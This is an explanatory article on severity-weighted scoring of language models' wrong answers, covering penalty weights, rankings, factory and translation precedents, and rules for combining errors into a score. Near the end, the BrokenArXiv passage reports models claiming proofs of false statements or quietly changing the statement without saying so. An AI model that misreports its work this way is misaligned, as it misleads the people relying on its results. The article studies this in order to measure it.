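# Severity-weighted scoring of wrong model answers: how penalties are set and when they change model rankings

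## Marking wrong answers by how bad they are

Severity-weighted scoring deducts points for a wrong answer according to how serious its mistake is. A person or a model finds the mistakes in a set of answers, sorts them into kinds or levels, deducts a set number of points for each, and adds up the deductions. Researchers use the totals to rank language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Telephone manufacturers and translation companies rated their own products in much the same way decades earlier.

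Most benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which researchers compare models, work more simply. They mark each answer right or wrong and report final-answer accuracy, the share of questions on which a model's final answer is correct, whatever its reasoning. Accuracy is easy to measure because a program can check each answer against a key and nobody has to decide which mistakes matter most, but it treats all wrong answers the same.

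Suppose a mathematics problem has the answer 56. One model applies a valid method correctly until the last line, where it writes that 7 × 8 is 54. Another model cites a theorem that does not exist and answers 12. A single right-or-wrong mark gives both models zero and hides the first model's sound reasoning. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) classes cases like the first as reasoning false negatives, in which the derivation is sound but the model then rounds badly or copies the wrong option from a multiple-choice list. The paper also describes the reverse case, in which two arithmetic errors cancel out and full marks hide a faulty derivation.

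Accuracy can also hide a difference between groups of models. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), researchers added a red herring to each problem in a graduate economics exam without changing its substance or correct answer. Accuracy fell by about twelve percentage points whether or not a model reasoned by default. But models without a reasoning mode settled on a single wrong answer, while reasoning models' answers varied.

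Some answers that score zero are not mistakes. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark on Australian clinical policy, uses exact-match marking, and models lost the mark for writing "the entire limb" where the key had the same words joined by an underscore. When the developers changed nine questions so that models chose from a list, the count of apparent reasoning failures fell from 168 to 77, though the paper acknowledges that part of the drop may have come from the list making the questions easier. On a later version of the benchmark, 76.7% of 3,398 results were correct, 20.1% were failures of recall, 2.4% were failures of reasoning, and in the remaining 0.8% something had distracted the model. About six in seven wrong answers were therefore failures of recall, which can't be worked out from the 76.7% alone.

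### Types, levels and penalties

A breakdown like that one sorts mistakes by error type, such as an arithmetic slip, a wrong method or an invented fact, but does not rank them. To rank them, an evaluator needs to give each mistake a severity level on an ordered scale, such as minor, major and critical. W3C's *MQM Terminology*, a glossary for people who assess translations, defines the level by the error's effect on the usability of the text.

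An error's type does not determine its severity. An arithmetic slip in the last digit is harmless in a road distance but may be harmful in a drug dose. Evaluators therefore often record type and severity separately. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators give each translation error a category and, independently, a severity. *The Weakest Link* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, does something similar for mathematics. Its grading prompt lists the kinds of mistake that count as errors, including bad arithmetic, invalid inference and misuse of a theorem, and has a separate line on which the grader writes "Critical" or "Non-critical".

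Two levels are enough for that prompt. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a benchmark of error severity in language models, uses nine, from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. An answer gets 0.5 for a trivial imprecision that would not mislead a careful reader, and 1.0 if it is essentially right but gets a detail wrong, such as someone's middle name. Evaluators can average these levels directly because they are numbers. Schemes with named levels also need a penalty weight, which is the number of points assigned to one error of a given type or severity level.

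The rest is arithmetic. A model's error profile is the count of its errors at each severity level. Multiply each count by the penalty weight for that level, add the products, and the result is the weighted error score, where lower is better. With three levels, counts *n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃ and weights *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃,

weighted error score = *w*₁*n*₁ + *w*₂*n*₂ + *w*₃*n*₃.

### Four models and 100 questions

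Four imaginary models, A to D, each answer the same 100 questions. To keep the sums simple, every wrong answer contains exactly one error and every right answer contains none. Each error is one of three types. The evaluator treats a slip as minor, a wrong method as major and a fabrication (a made-up theorem or fact) as critical, so in this example an error's type determines its severity. The label 1/5/25 means one point for a slip, five for a wrong method and 25 for a fabrication.

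| Model | Slips | Wrong methods | Fabrications | Accuracy | Score at 1/1/1 | Score at 1/2/3 | Score at 1/5/25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 20 | 23 | 48 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 2 | 86% | 14 | 26 | 94 |
| C | 12 | 3 | 2 | 83% | 17 | 24 | 77 |
| D | 18 | 2 | 2 | 78% | 22 | 28 | 78 |

Model A made 18 slips, one wrong-method error and one fabrication. With penalties of 1, 5 and 25 points respectively, its total penalty is 18 + 5 + 25 = 48 points.

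Equal weights reproduce the accuracy ranking of B, C, A, D, because the score is then just the number of wrong answers. The gentle 1/2/3 scale already puts A first and drops B to third. At 1/5/25 the order is A, C, D, B. B, the most accurate of the four models, is now last, behind D, which got eight more questions wrong. Both made two fabrications, but B falls behind because its eight wrong methods add 40 points to its penalty. C and D finish one point apart, although C answered five more questions correctly.

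The columns differ only in the penalties they apply. The models, their answers and the judgements of what went wrong in each answer are the same.

To say how different two such rankings are, researchers use a rank correlation, a number from −1 (one ranking is the other reversed) to 1 (they are identical). Kendall's tau, the easier of the two usual versions to compute by hand, looks at every pair of models and asks whether both rankings put the same one ahead:

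tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) ÷ number of pairs.

Four models make six pairs. The rankings at 1/1/1 and 1/5/25 both place A and C above D, but they disagree on the other four pairs, so tau is (2 − 4) ÷ 6, or about −0.33. Between 1/1/1 and 1/2/3, tau is 0, with three pairs in agreement and three in disagreement. Spearman's rho, which uses how many places each model moves, is −0.4 for the first comparison. With so few models, small changes in ranking have a large effect on these figures, and swapping one pair of neighbours changes tau by about 0.33.

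### Hard questions and bad mistakes

Severity weighting is easy to confuse with difficulty weighting, another alternative to plain accuracy, which gives more credit for harder questions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) present a developed version of difficulty weighting in *EIP*. From a table of which models got which questions right, they compute a difficulty score for each question and a competency score for each model. A question's difficulty rises when competent models fail it, and a model's competency rises when it solves difficult questions. Because each set of scores depends on the other, the calculation updates both repeatedly until they settle.

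Zhang and colleagues tried this on 30 models and 35,550 questions, and the resulting ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.85 with the accuracy ranking. This means that about 33 of the 435 pairs of models changed order. They note that the changes were mostly among models that were close together. A few changes were large. Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model with 20.2% accuracy, ranked above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, which had 30.49%, because Qwen2-0.5B solved 5.5% of the hard questions and DeepSeek-Chat-Lite solved only 2.4%.

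Weighting questions by difficulty is a real improvement on treating them all alike, but it doesn't account for the kind of mistake a model makes. If two models miss exactly the same questions, they tie under any difficulty weighting, even if one made only slips and the other only fabrications. Severity penalties, in turn, don't account for difficulty, so two models with the same number of each kind of error tie under any set of penalty weights, even if one failed on research-level problems and the other on primary-school sums.

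An evaluator could weight answers by both question difficulty and error severity. The method in Zhang and colleagues also accepts partial credit, with any grade between 0 and 1 for each answer, so the grade could fall as the error gets more severe. The two sets of weights would still need separate justifications. If a model fabricates a citation in reply to an easy question, for example, the evaluator has to decide how much the severity of the error and the easiness of the question should each count in the combined score.

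### From telephone parts to translations

The arithmetic goes back at least to the 1920s. Dodge (1928), in *A Method of Rating Manufactured Product*, described how inspectors rated equipment entering the plant of the Bell System, the American telephone network. Dodge called the percentage of parts without defects, the factory's equivalent of accuracy, "not a very satisfactory yardstick" for complex products, because defects of different kinds are not equally serious, and defects of the same kind vary in seriousness with how far a part deviates from its specification.

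Dodge's condensers are an example of the second point. The specification required a capacity between 0.099 and 0.101 microfarads. A condenser slightly outside those limits had a serious defect, and one below 0.098 or above 0.102 had a very serious one. A go/no-go gauge set to the specification would have rejected both without distinguishing between them.

The scheme had four classes of defect, judged by the trouble they would cause the consumer. Class A covered anything that made a unit totally unfit for service, such as a telephone transmitter without its carbon, or that might injure someone. Class D covered small blemishes that would never cause a failure. Each defect earned a number of "demerits", and in Dodge's worked example the four classes carried 100, 60, 25 and 5. Dividing the demerits by the number of units inspected gave demerits per unit:

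demerits per unit = *w*₁*d*₁/*n*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂/*n*₂ + …,

where *w* is the weight for a type of defect, *d* the number of such defects and *n* the number of units inspected for it.

In the example, inspectors examined 111,351 units of a telephone exchange apparatus over a reference period. They found 830 Class A defects, 170 Class B, 254 Class C and 173 Class D, for a rate of 0.90 demerits per unit. Class A made up 58% of the defects and 83% of the demerits. Class D made up 12% of the defects but less than 1% of the demerits, so eliminating all of these blemishes would barely have changed a factory's rating.

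Dodge also pointed out that only the relative sizes of the weights matter. Weights of 2/10/50 would double every score in the last column of the four-model table without changing the order. The method was used to compare competitors as well as to track one factory over time. One of the paper's charts, which works like a model leaderboard, follows three companies that supplied similar material and shows two of them doing consistently better work than the third.

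Translation companies adopted similar schemes in the 1990s, when reviewers began counting errors on spreadsheet scorecards, some of which penalized major errors more than minor ones. The error categories varied from company to company. In *Multidimensional Quality Metrics*, Lommel, Burchardt and Uszkoreit (2013) tried to standardize them with MQM, a shared catalogue of 108 kinds of translation problem from which each user would pick the relevant few. Their default penalties were 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors, taken from an existing industry scheme, the LISA QA Model. A later MQM tutorial, *Preliminary Stage*, gives the defaults as 1, 5 and 25, with a fourth level, neutral, that carries no penalty.

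Translation researchers openly borrow from factory inspection, though it is not clear that any of them took the idea from Dodge. In *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024) recommend industrial methods of statistical quality control for samples shorter than about a page, because they consider a score from counted errors too uncertain to use at that length.

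Freitag and colleagues brought MQM into machine translation research on a large scale, applying it to ten sets of human and machine translations in each of two language pairs. They gave penalties of 1 point for most minor errors, 5 for most major ones and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse. One human translation into German had ranked last of the ten in the official evaluation of a 2020 translation contest, but it ranked third under the new scoring. The weights can't explain all of that change, because the new study also used different raters and instructions. Their effect is clearer within the Chinese–English results, where one human translator had the worst score of all ten entries for minor errors but still finished second overall, because the machines made so many more major ones.

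*LQM* (Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues, 2026) still used the 1/5/25 weights to score six language models translating between English and seven Arabic dialects. Annotators marked 6,113 errors and gave each a type and a severity, but the penalty depended only on severity, so a wrong dialect and a misplaced comma counted the same if the annotator judged them equally severe. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro came first in nine of the twelve translation directions.

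## What makes one reasoning error more serious than another

Suppose a child weighs 20 kg and needs 0.5 mg of a drug per kilogram. A model sets up the multiplication correctly but misplaces the decimal point and answers 100 mg instead of 10 mg. Classified by type, this error is only a slip, but it could lead to the child being given a tenfold overdose.

People usually call one reasoning error worse than another on one of four grounds: what it shows about the model's understanding, how much later reasoning it spoils, how easily a reader would notice it, or what happens if someone acts on it. Designers of scoring schemes don't always separate these grounds, and the same mistakes can rank in a different order depending on which one they use.

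### Four grounds for severity

**Understanding.** A student who writes 3 × 7 = 22 probably knows how to multiply, but one who adds fractions by adding the tops and then the bottoms will get nearly every such sum wrong. In *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning*, Yang and Li (2026) sort wrong answers by cause into five classes adapted from research on programming students: a slip in an otherwise correct solution, a missing fact or formula, a misconception, a wrong choice of procedure, and "structural blindness" (failing to see how the parts of a problem interact). They don't rank the classes, but every class except the slip gives some reason to expect failures on similar questions.

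A single written answer is weak evidence of what caused the error in it. Yang and Li asked GPT-5 to write wrong answers of a given class and judged that 18 of 100 drafts did not fit the class, while the rate was only 8% when GPT-5 was the judge. Asking the model the same question several times gives better evidence, because a false belief should recur more consistently than a slip.

An error is more serious when it spreads to later steps. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that traces which steps of a model's reasoning depend on which, and marks a step as "polluted" if an earlier error has reached it. In one 97-step solution, a single mistake in borrowing led to impossible values, such as 10 for a single digit, and the model repeatedly went back to adjust earlier digits.

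The position of an error therefore matters as well as its kind. Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, marked models' answers to university physics problems. On an electromagnetism question worth 11 marks, nearly every early model calculated the flux correctly but lost one mark for getting the direction of the induced current wrong in the last step. On a mechanics question, two models misread the diagram at the start and took a horizontal force to be parallel to a slope. This was also an error about direction, but it left the derivation that followed deeply flawed, and the models lost far more marks.

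**Noticeability.** A digit of 10 is obviously wrong, so a reader will look for the cause. Other errors are easy to miss. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares model graders that have reference material, such as a model solution or marking scheme, with graders that don't. On a proof from the Putnam mathematics competition, the grader with reference material found an inequality that fails for some values and gave 1 point out of 7. The grader without it rated the proof essentially correct and gave all 7, so a person relying on that grader would have had no warning of the error.

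Dodge's classes of telephone defect and W3C's severity levels for translations both base severity on consequences, which depend on who will use the product or text and for what. The 100 mg answer, for example, does little damage in a homework exercise. For this reason, medical evaluators have their own scales of harm to the patient.

These grounds often rate the same error differently. The misplaced decimal is weak evidence about the model's understanding and, on the last line of a solution, affects no later reasoning, but it could have terrible consequences. A model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. The error harms nobody and a check of the final answer misses it, but the model has used a rule that fails for almost every other fraction. The borrowing mistake spread a long way, but it produced values so strange that even the model detected them.

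The dose error is the worst of the three when judged by consequences, the fraction error when judged by understanding, and the borrowing error when judged by spread. Facts about the errors can't settle which criterion should take priority. A tutor has good reason to care most about understanding, and a hospital about consequences. An evaluator who publishes a single severity scale has chosen which criterion to prioritize, whether or not the scale's definitions make that clear.

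### Two scales for reasoning errors

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, chose a version of the first ground. Their system has several language models read a solution independently and then combines their findings into one list of defects, each with a severity level:

- **Neutral** (0): not a flaw, only a different valid approach or style.
- **Minor** (1): a small imprecision that doesn't affect the outcome, such as rounding or notation.
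- **Major** (2): a significant but localized error, such as one arithmetic slip, an omitted constraint or a misread data point.
- **Fatal** (3): an error that teaches a false general rule or fact, such as a wrong formula or fabricated evidence.

Wang and colleagues want to keep bad reasoning out of training data, so they judge an error by what a model would learn from it. Whether the final answer is still correct does not determine whether the error is "fatal". One of their examples of a fatal error concerns Rittinger's law, which relates the energy needed to grind a material to the size of its particles. The faulty solution uses the inverse square root of particle size instead of the inverse of particle size. A model that learned this version would get other grinding problems wrong too. A model would probably learn nothing general from one bad multiplication, so they class an arithmetic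 slip as only "major", however large the resulting error.

Kim, Cho and Han (2026), in *Collaborative Reasoning Distillation via Cross-Feedback and Coherent Curation*, also select training material. Distillation means training a small model on the output of larger ones, and in their method judge models score each step of the larger models' solutions from 0 to 10, with higher scores for better steps. Flawless steps get 10.0, and correct but inefficient ones get 8.0 to 9.9. Below that, the rubric has three types of error:

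- **Execution errors** (6.0–7.9): wrong arithmetic, a lost sign, a miscopied value or a count that is off by one.
- **Reasoning errors** (3.0–5.9): breaking a condition of the problem, missing a case, or using a theorem whose preconditions don't hold.
- **Logic breakdowns** (0–2.9): invented theorems, unjustified leaps, circular arguments and contradictions.

A step scores at least 6.0 if changing a single value would fix it. Any other step scores at least 3.0 if it has some mathematical basis.

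In one geometry problem from the paper, a model had to find how much of a triangle lies outside a circle, but it considered only one of two possible positions for the circle's centre. This missing case scored 3.6. The model then got a negative area and took its absolute value, which scored 0.8. The low score seems right, since the negative area clearly showed that something had gone wrong and taking the absolute value hid the problem.

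| Mistake | Wang and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Odd but readable notation | Minor | 8.0–9.9 |
| One arithmetic slip | Major | 6.0–7.9 |
| Ignored constraint | Major | 3.0–5.9 |
| Wrong formula | Fatal | No exact entry; a misused theorem gets 3.0–5.9 |
| Fabrication | Fatal | 0–2.9 |

The two scales rank these mistakes in much the same order but divide them into severity levels at different points. Wang and colleagues treat a slip and an ignored constraint as equally bad because neither teaches a false rule. Kim and colleagues separate them because correcting one number fixes a slip but not a solution that ignored a constraint. A wrong formula is fatal on Wang and colleagues' scale but probably falls in the middle band on Kim and colleagues' scale.

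Neither scale accounts for the consequences of an error. The tenfold overdose counts as major on the first, but as a "minor slip" on the second because changing one value would fix it. Ignoring consequences is defensible when choosing training data, but it would be a poor way to choose a model for a hospital. Because Kim and colleagues fix a score band for each error type, their judges can score two arithmetic slips only about two points apart, even if one is critical and the other harmless.

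Neither scale scores errors by how noticeable they are, but noticeability can still affect the scores. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that plausible but incorrect steps can receive high scores. An error that is hard to spot may therefore count as mild or as no error, even though it is more likely to mislead readers.

The evidence that these levels measure what their definitions describe is limited. Wang and colleagues compared their system with human annotations only on which steps were faulty, treating minor, major and fatal defects alike, and they say this doesn't validate the severity labels. Some indirect support comes from 1,920 solutions by one model, Nemotron-3-super, to problems from the AIME 2026 mathematics competition. Solutions with a wrong final answer had an average of 4.86 defects, about five times the 0.99 in solutions with a correct one. They had an average of 2.31 fatal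 defects, about fourteen times the 0.17 in correct solutions. The fatal label therefore marks something associated with wrong answers, though not necessarily a false general rule.

In another experiment, the same model retried 877 solutions in which the system had found faults. It reached the correct answer 71.2% of the time when it was told only which steps were faulty, and 76.2% when it was also given a description and severity level for each fault. The experiment didn't test severity separately, so the descriptions could account for all of that gain.

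### Several mistakes in one answer

Both scales apply to a single defect or step. An answer can contain several, and the evaluator then needs a rule for which ones count. Suppose a model has to find how many positive whole numbers divide 360, and writes:

1. 360 = 2⁴ × 3² × 5.
2. The number of divisors is the product of the exponents.
3. 4 × 2 × 1 = 8.

Step 1 contains a slip, because 360 is 2³ × 3² × 5. Step 2 uses a wrong formula, because the correct rule adds 1 to each exponent before multiplying. The right answer is 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. Either mistake alone would have produced a wrong answer, 30 from the slip and 6 from the wrong formula.

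*MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of faulty mathematics questions and answers. Annotators solve each problem, go through the answer in order, and label the first error that invalidates it as a logic, computational or expression error. They ignore later mistakes that follow from that error. They also exclude items whose independent errors they can't reliably order, and try to keep only answers with a single typical error type.

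Because this rule records only the first mistake, the divisor solution gets the label "computational error" and the wrong formula isn't recorded. If the model had stated its formula before factorizing 360, the same two mistakes would have been labeled "logic error". One worked example in Liang and colleagues has the errors in that order. An equation contradicts a condition of the problem, a later line adds 5 + 5 + 2 to get 10, and the annotators label only the logic error. The rule saves annotators from having to decide which mistake is worse, but this is a weakness for severity weighting because the first mistake isn't necessarily the most serious.

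In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) had Gemini-2.5-Pro give each wrong answer one label, for the most critical mistake leading to the wrong result. The categories are problem comprehension, conceptual, reasoning, calculation and output generation. The divisor solution would most likely be labeled "conceptual", which covers misused formulas. But the grader must already have some idea of what makes a mistake critical, and the five categories don't provide one because they aren't ranked by severity.

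When each answer gets only one label, an increase in one type of error can also lower the recorded share of another. Barua and colleagues found that reasoning errors made up 47.6% of the labels when the model reasoned in English and 34.4% when it reasoned in the language of the question, while output failures such as endless repetition rose from 0.7% to 11.3%. The model may have made fewer reasoning errors in the other languages, or it may have made just as many, some of them in answers that were labeled for a more conspicuous failure instead.

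In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) sorted 583 answers that had failed an automatic check into 21 classes by hand, and an answer could belong to more than one class. The divisor solution would go under both "incorrect numerical calculations" and "misremembering theorems and formulas". The class totals add up to 634, so most answers had only one label. Fifteen of the labels mark answers that turned out to be correct or questions with a faulty key. They counted the answers in each class rather than individual mistakes, so an answer with five arithmetic slips counts once under arithmetic.

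With penalties of 1 point for a slip and 5 for a wrong method, as in the four-model example, the divisor solution loses 1 point under the earliest-error rule, 5 under the most-critical rule and 6 if every mistake counts. Two evaluators could therefore agree on every mistake and every penalty weight and still publish different scores. Counting every mistake keeps the most information, but evaluators must then decide what counts as a separate mistake.

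### Errors carried forward

Step 3 of the divisor solution multiplies correctly. It gives the wrong answer only because steps 1 and 2 supplied the wrong numbers and the wrong rule. Evaluators disagree about whether a step like this is an error.

Wang and colleagues tell their graders to count a step that builds on an error as defective and to give it the same severity as the original mistake. Step 3 would therefore be fatal, like the formula in step 2. This fits poorly with their own definition of a fatal error, because "4 × 2 × 1 = 8" does not teach a false rule. Kim and colleagues also lower the scores of mathematical steps that come after a solution departs from the correct one. Liang and colleagues' rule has the opposite effect, since it keeps only the original error and drops those that follow from it.

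The difference grows with the length of the solution. If a model makes one mistake in step 2 of ten and reasons correctly from it afterward, inheritance counts nine defective steps, while the earliest-error rule counts one mistake. Under inheritance, a model that writes long solutions would look worse than one that makes the same mistake and stops. Wang and colleagues warn that their per-step figures also depend on how finely the software divides the text into steps. Of the 8,711 steps their system marked in the AIME solutions, 3,681 were fatal, more than at any other severity level. One common defect was reasoning at length from a false premise without correcting it, and nearly all such steps were fatal. Inheritance probably accounts for some of the fatal steps.

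Marking every affected step makes sense for someone who needs to know which parts of a text are safe to train on or rely on, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the model made. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* treats penalizing the same error repeatedly as a grading fault. Some proofs lost several checkpoints for a single conceptual error and then received a general deduction for a "major error" as well, which reduced solutions with substantial progress to 0 out of 7.

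An evaluator can avoid this by penalizing the original mistake once and separately recording how far it spread. *RefGrader* (2025), a system for grading competition proofs, partly supports this by instructing the grader to document how each error reaches later steps.

### Correct answers from bad reasoning

A model that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes gets full marks if only the final answer is scored. Donaldson and colleagues would give it zero, because they gave full credit for valid alternative methods but none for correct answers forced out of flawed steps. The evaluator has to choose between these two treatments before looking at any errors, because a study that examines only answers marked wrong, as those of Barua and colleagues and Yoshida and colleagues did, can't find this kind of mistake.

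Reasoning defects may not be rare in solutions with the correct final answer. In the AIME experiment, Wang and colleagues reported at least one defect above neutral in 505 of 1,536 such solutions, about a third. The system itself flagged these defects, and some are presumably false alarms.

A useful test of a reasoning error's severity is whether the conclusion would still stand without the faulty step. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes solutions that follow a wrong path but correct themselves near the end, and multiple-choice answers that a model reaches by ruling out options in a way close to guessing. The near-guess is worse because the final answer still rests on it. A corrected solution no longer depends on its false start, and *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* lists penalizing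 early missteps in a proof that ends up correct as a grading fault.

### Things left out

An omission is harder to classify because there is no wrong line to point at. If a model solving *x*² = 9 answers only *x* = 3, it has missed a case, which is a logic error for Liang and colleagues and a reasoning error, worth 3.0 to 5.9, for Kim and colleagues. If the model gives both solutions but skips the line that takes the square root, Liang and colleagues would call the missing step an expression error at most. Only the first omission changes the answer, which seems the right basis for treating them differently.

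Graders sometimes treat a trivial omission as a serious error. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* reports that its model grader sometimes treated a long stretch of a proof as unproven because a trivial step before it was missing, and gave far less credit than a human would have. Human marking schemes can be strict in a similar way. In the physics study by Donaldson and colleagues, models repeatedly lost marks for not stating that light is an electromagnetic wave, which the researchers attributed to a peculiarity of the mark scheme rather than a misunderstanding of physics.

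Unfinished solutions need their own grading rule. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) instructs the grader to work out what the student meant by continuing an incomplete or unclear solution in the direction the student was heading, with as few assumptions as possible. The grader then gives credit only for what the student wrote. *RefGrader* is harsher on solutions that take a different route from the expected one, giving no credit for an incomplete main step even if its central idea is correct.

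Searching for a false step also works least well when the error is an omission. A model might give the right single dose of a child's medicine but leave out the daily maximum. Every sentence is true, so a grader looking for the first false statement finds none, but a parent who repeats the dose too often could seriously harm the child. To catch such an omission, the evaluator has to decide in advance what a safe answer must contain.

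## Turning a list of errors into a score

The combining rule, which is the formula that turns an answer's errors into one number, can change which of two answers scores better even when graders agree on every error and its severity. Suppose answer P has six minor errors, such as rounding and notation slips, and answer Q has one major error, a wrong formula. With penalty weights of 1 for a minor error and 5 for a major one, P loses 6 points in total and Q loses 5, so Q scores better. If the evaluator counts only the worst error in each answer, P loses 1 point and Q loses 5, so P scores better.

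The table applies six such rules to the two answers. *S* is the sum of an answer's penalties, and lower figures are better throughout.

| Rule | Penalty for one answer | P | Q | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | *S* | 6 | 5 | Q |
| Sum divided by length | 100 × *S* ÷ words | 5.0 | 8.3 | P |
| Worst error only | largest single penalty | 1 | 5 | P |
| Sum with a ceiling | *S*, but never more than 5 | 5 | 5 | Tie |
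| Cap after a severe error | *S*, but at least 10 if any error is major | 6 | 10 | P |
| Strict priority | compare major errors first, then minor | 0 major | 1 major | P |

The fifth rule caps an answer's mark, with the cap written as a penalty. If answers start with 20 marks and an answer with a major error can get at most 10, the penalty for a major error is at least 10 marks.

### Sums and lengths

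An evaluator who uses a plain sum assumes that errors don't interact. The sixth minor error adds the same penalty as the first, and five minor errors always carry the same total penalty as one major error. This suits an editor who has to correct every mistake, because each correction adds work, but it is less suitable for a reader who only needs the formula from the answer.

A summed penalty also grows with the length of the text. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), a study of how people grade translations, gives the example of a translated passage with two major errors, which scores −10. If the same passage and translation appear twice, the score drops to −20, although the translation is no worse.

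Dividing by length solves this, on the assumption that correct text dilutes an error. Magdy and colleagues do so in LQM, their scheme for Arabic dialects:

LQM score = max(0, 100 × (1 − *S* ÷ *L*)),

where *L* is the number of words in the translation and the weights are 1, 5 and 25. A flawless translation scores 100. One critical error in a 20-word sentence gives 100 × (1 − 25/20) = −25, which the formula raises to 0. The same error leaves 50 points in a 50-word sentence and 75 in a 100-word one.

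The source text largely determines the length of a translation, but a model's answer to a question can be any length, so dividing the penalty by length rewards padding. Adding 60 words of harmless background would cut Q's penalty from 8.3 to 4.2 per 100 words and put Q ahead of P. Dividing by the length of a reference solution instead would remove that incentive.

Even in translation, division doesn't make scores independent of length. When Magdy and colleagues split the Egyptian-to-English results by length, all six models scored higher on sentences of more than 22 tokens (roughly words) than on those of 14 or fewer. Gemini-2.5-Pro, for example, scored 80.0 on the longer sentences and 66.1 on the shorter ones.

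### Floors and ceilings

The "max(0, …)" in the LQM formula sets a floor of zero. Every sentence with at least one penalty point per word scores zero, so a 20-word sentence with one critical error scores the same as one with four. About 69% of the sentences in the length analysis had 22 tokens or fewer, short enough for a single critical error to reduce the score to zero.

The floor can also distort averages. Suppose two models each translate two 20-word sentences. The first makes two major errors in each sentence and scores 50 both times. The second translates one sentence perfectly but makes four critical errors in the other, so it scores 100 and 0. Both average 50, although the first model has 20 penalty points and the second has 100.

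To avoid this, an evaluator can add up the penalties for all the sentences, divide by the total number of words, and apply the floor only once, at the end. The first model still scores 50, but the second now scores 0. Magdy and colleagues recalculated five of their twelve translation directions this way. From English to Egyptian, Command-R7B's score fell from 35.89 to 9.9, while no other model's score moved by more than four points. Applying the floor to each sentence had probably hidden some very bad translations, though it may not account for the whole fall, because pooling also gives long sentences more influence.

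The rankings changed much less. With six models in each of five translation directions, only two of the 75 model pairs swapped places. Fanar-9B overtook Command-A in Yemeni-to-English translation, and Command-A overtook Gemini-2.5-Flash in Palestinian-to-English. Pooling doesn't remove the floor entirely, though. Command-R7B still scored 0.0 on the short Egyptian sentences, which could mean one penalty point per word or five.

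A ceiling on the total penalty does the same job as a floor under the score. *MQM-APE* (2024), which uses language models to find translation errors, scores each translation as

max(−25, −25*N*₃ − 5*N*₂ − *N*₁),

where *N*₃, *N*₂ and *N*₁ are the numbers of critical, major and minor errors. The paper's reason for the limit is that a grader may report too many errors and push the score excessively low. That is sensible protection against an overzealous grader, but one critical error, five major errors and 25 minor errors all score −25, and a second critical error costs nothing.

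The level of the ceiling also affects the ranking. P and Q tie in the table because the ceiling is 5. At 25, neither answer reaches it, and Q wins, as it does under a plain sum. Freitag and colleagues instead limited the number of errors, telling annotators to mark at most the five most severe in each segment (usually a sentence). If P were one segment, only five of its six minor errors would be marked, so it would lose 5 points and again tie with Q.

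### Worst errors and caps

Counting only the worst error makes sense when one mistake makes an answer useless. A prescription with a lethal dose is unusable even if its other lines are correct. But the rule gives an answer with one major error the same score as an answer with twenty.

A compromise is to count the worst error in each part of a text and add up the parts. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *PsyInterviewee*, do this for language models that play patients in practice mental health interviews. Each simulated patient has a fixed profile, and the main measure checks whether the profile supports what the patient says about symptoms and history. For each reply, only the worst error counts, at 0.8 points if minor, 1.8 if "material" (the middle level) and 3.0 if severe. Every faulty reply after the first adds another 0.2:

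penalty = sum of the worst error in each faulty reply + 0.2 × (faulty replies − 1),

score = max(1, 5 − penalty).

Under this rule, one material error gives a score of 3.2. Six minor errors give a score of 4.2 if they are all in one reply, but if each is in a different reply, the penalty is 4.8 + 1.0 = 5.8 and the score falls to the minimum of 1. Six minor errors can therefore score better or worse than one material error, depending on how many replies they are spread across.

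The scheme also caps the score at 2 if there is any severe error, and at 2.5 if two or more replies contain material errors. On the main measure, neither cap can change a score, because one severe error already reduces it from 5 to 2 and two material errors reduce it to 1.2.

A second measure covers unsupported precision, such as an invented date or frequency, and weights a severe error lower, at 2.5. The first cap does affect this measure, because an interview whose only faulty reply contains a severe error would otherwise score 2.5. An evaluator who adds a cap should check that it can change some scores under the chosen weights.

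The minimum of 1 had a much larger effect. With DeepSeek as the judge, a patient simulator called PSYCHE scored 1 on the main measure in all 30 interviews, each 25 turns long. Five minor errors in separate replies are enough to reach the minimum, so a simulator that makes a few small slips per interview can get the same score as one that invents most of the medical history.

A cap also differs from a deduction. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a test that asks models to prove false mathematical statements. A model gets 0 points for claiming a proof, 1 for proving a different statement without saying so, 2 for admitting that it changed the statement or couldn't prove it, and 3 for pointing out that the statement is false. If the changed statement still contradicts the true result in the source paper, the current version of the test caps the score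 at 1. An earlier version, which had a maximum of 2 points, subtracted one point instead.

| Model's response, if the changed statement is still false | Before adjustment | Subtract 1 | Cap at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the statement quietly | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Admits the change | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Subtraction rewards a model for admitting a change, but it gives an unadmitted change a zero, the same score as an outright false proof. The cap scores an unadmitted change differently from a false proof but gives no credit for admitting the change. Since the test is meant to measure honesty about failed proofs, subtraction, the older rule, seems better on this point.

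### Strict priority

Some evaluators may want a rule under which no number of minor errors can outweigh a major one. They can compare answers by the number of critical errors, then break ties by major errors and any remaining ties by minor errors. A weighted sum gives the same order if the weights are far enough apart.

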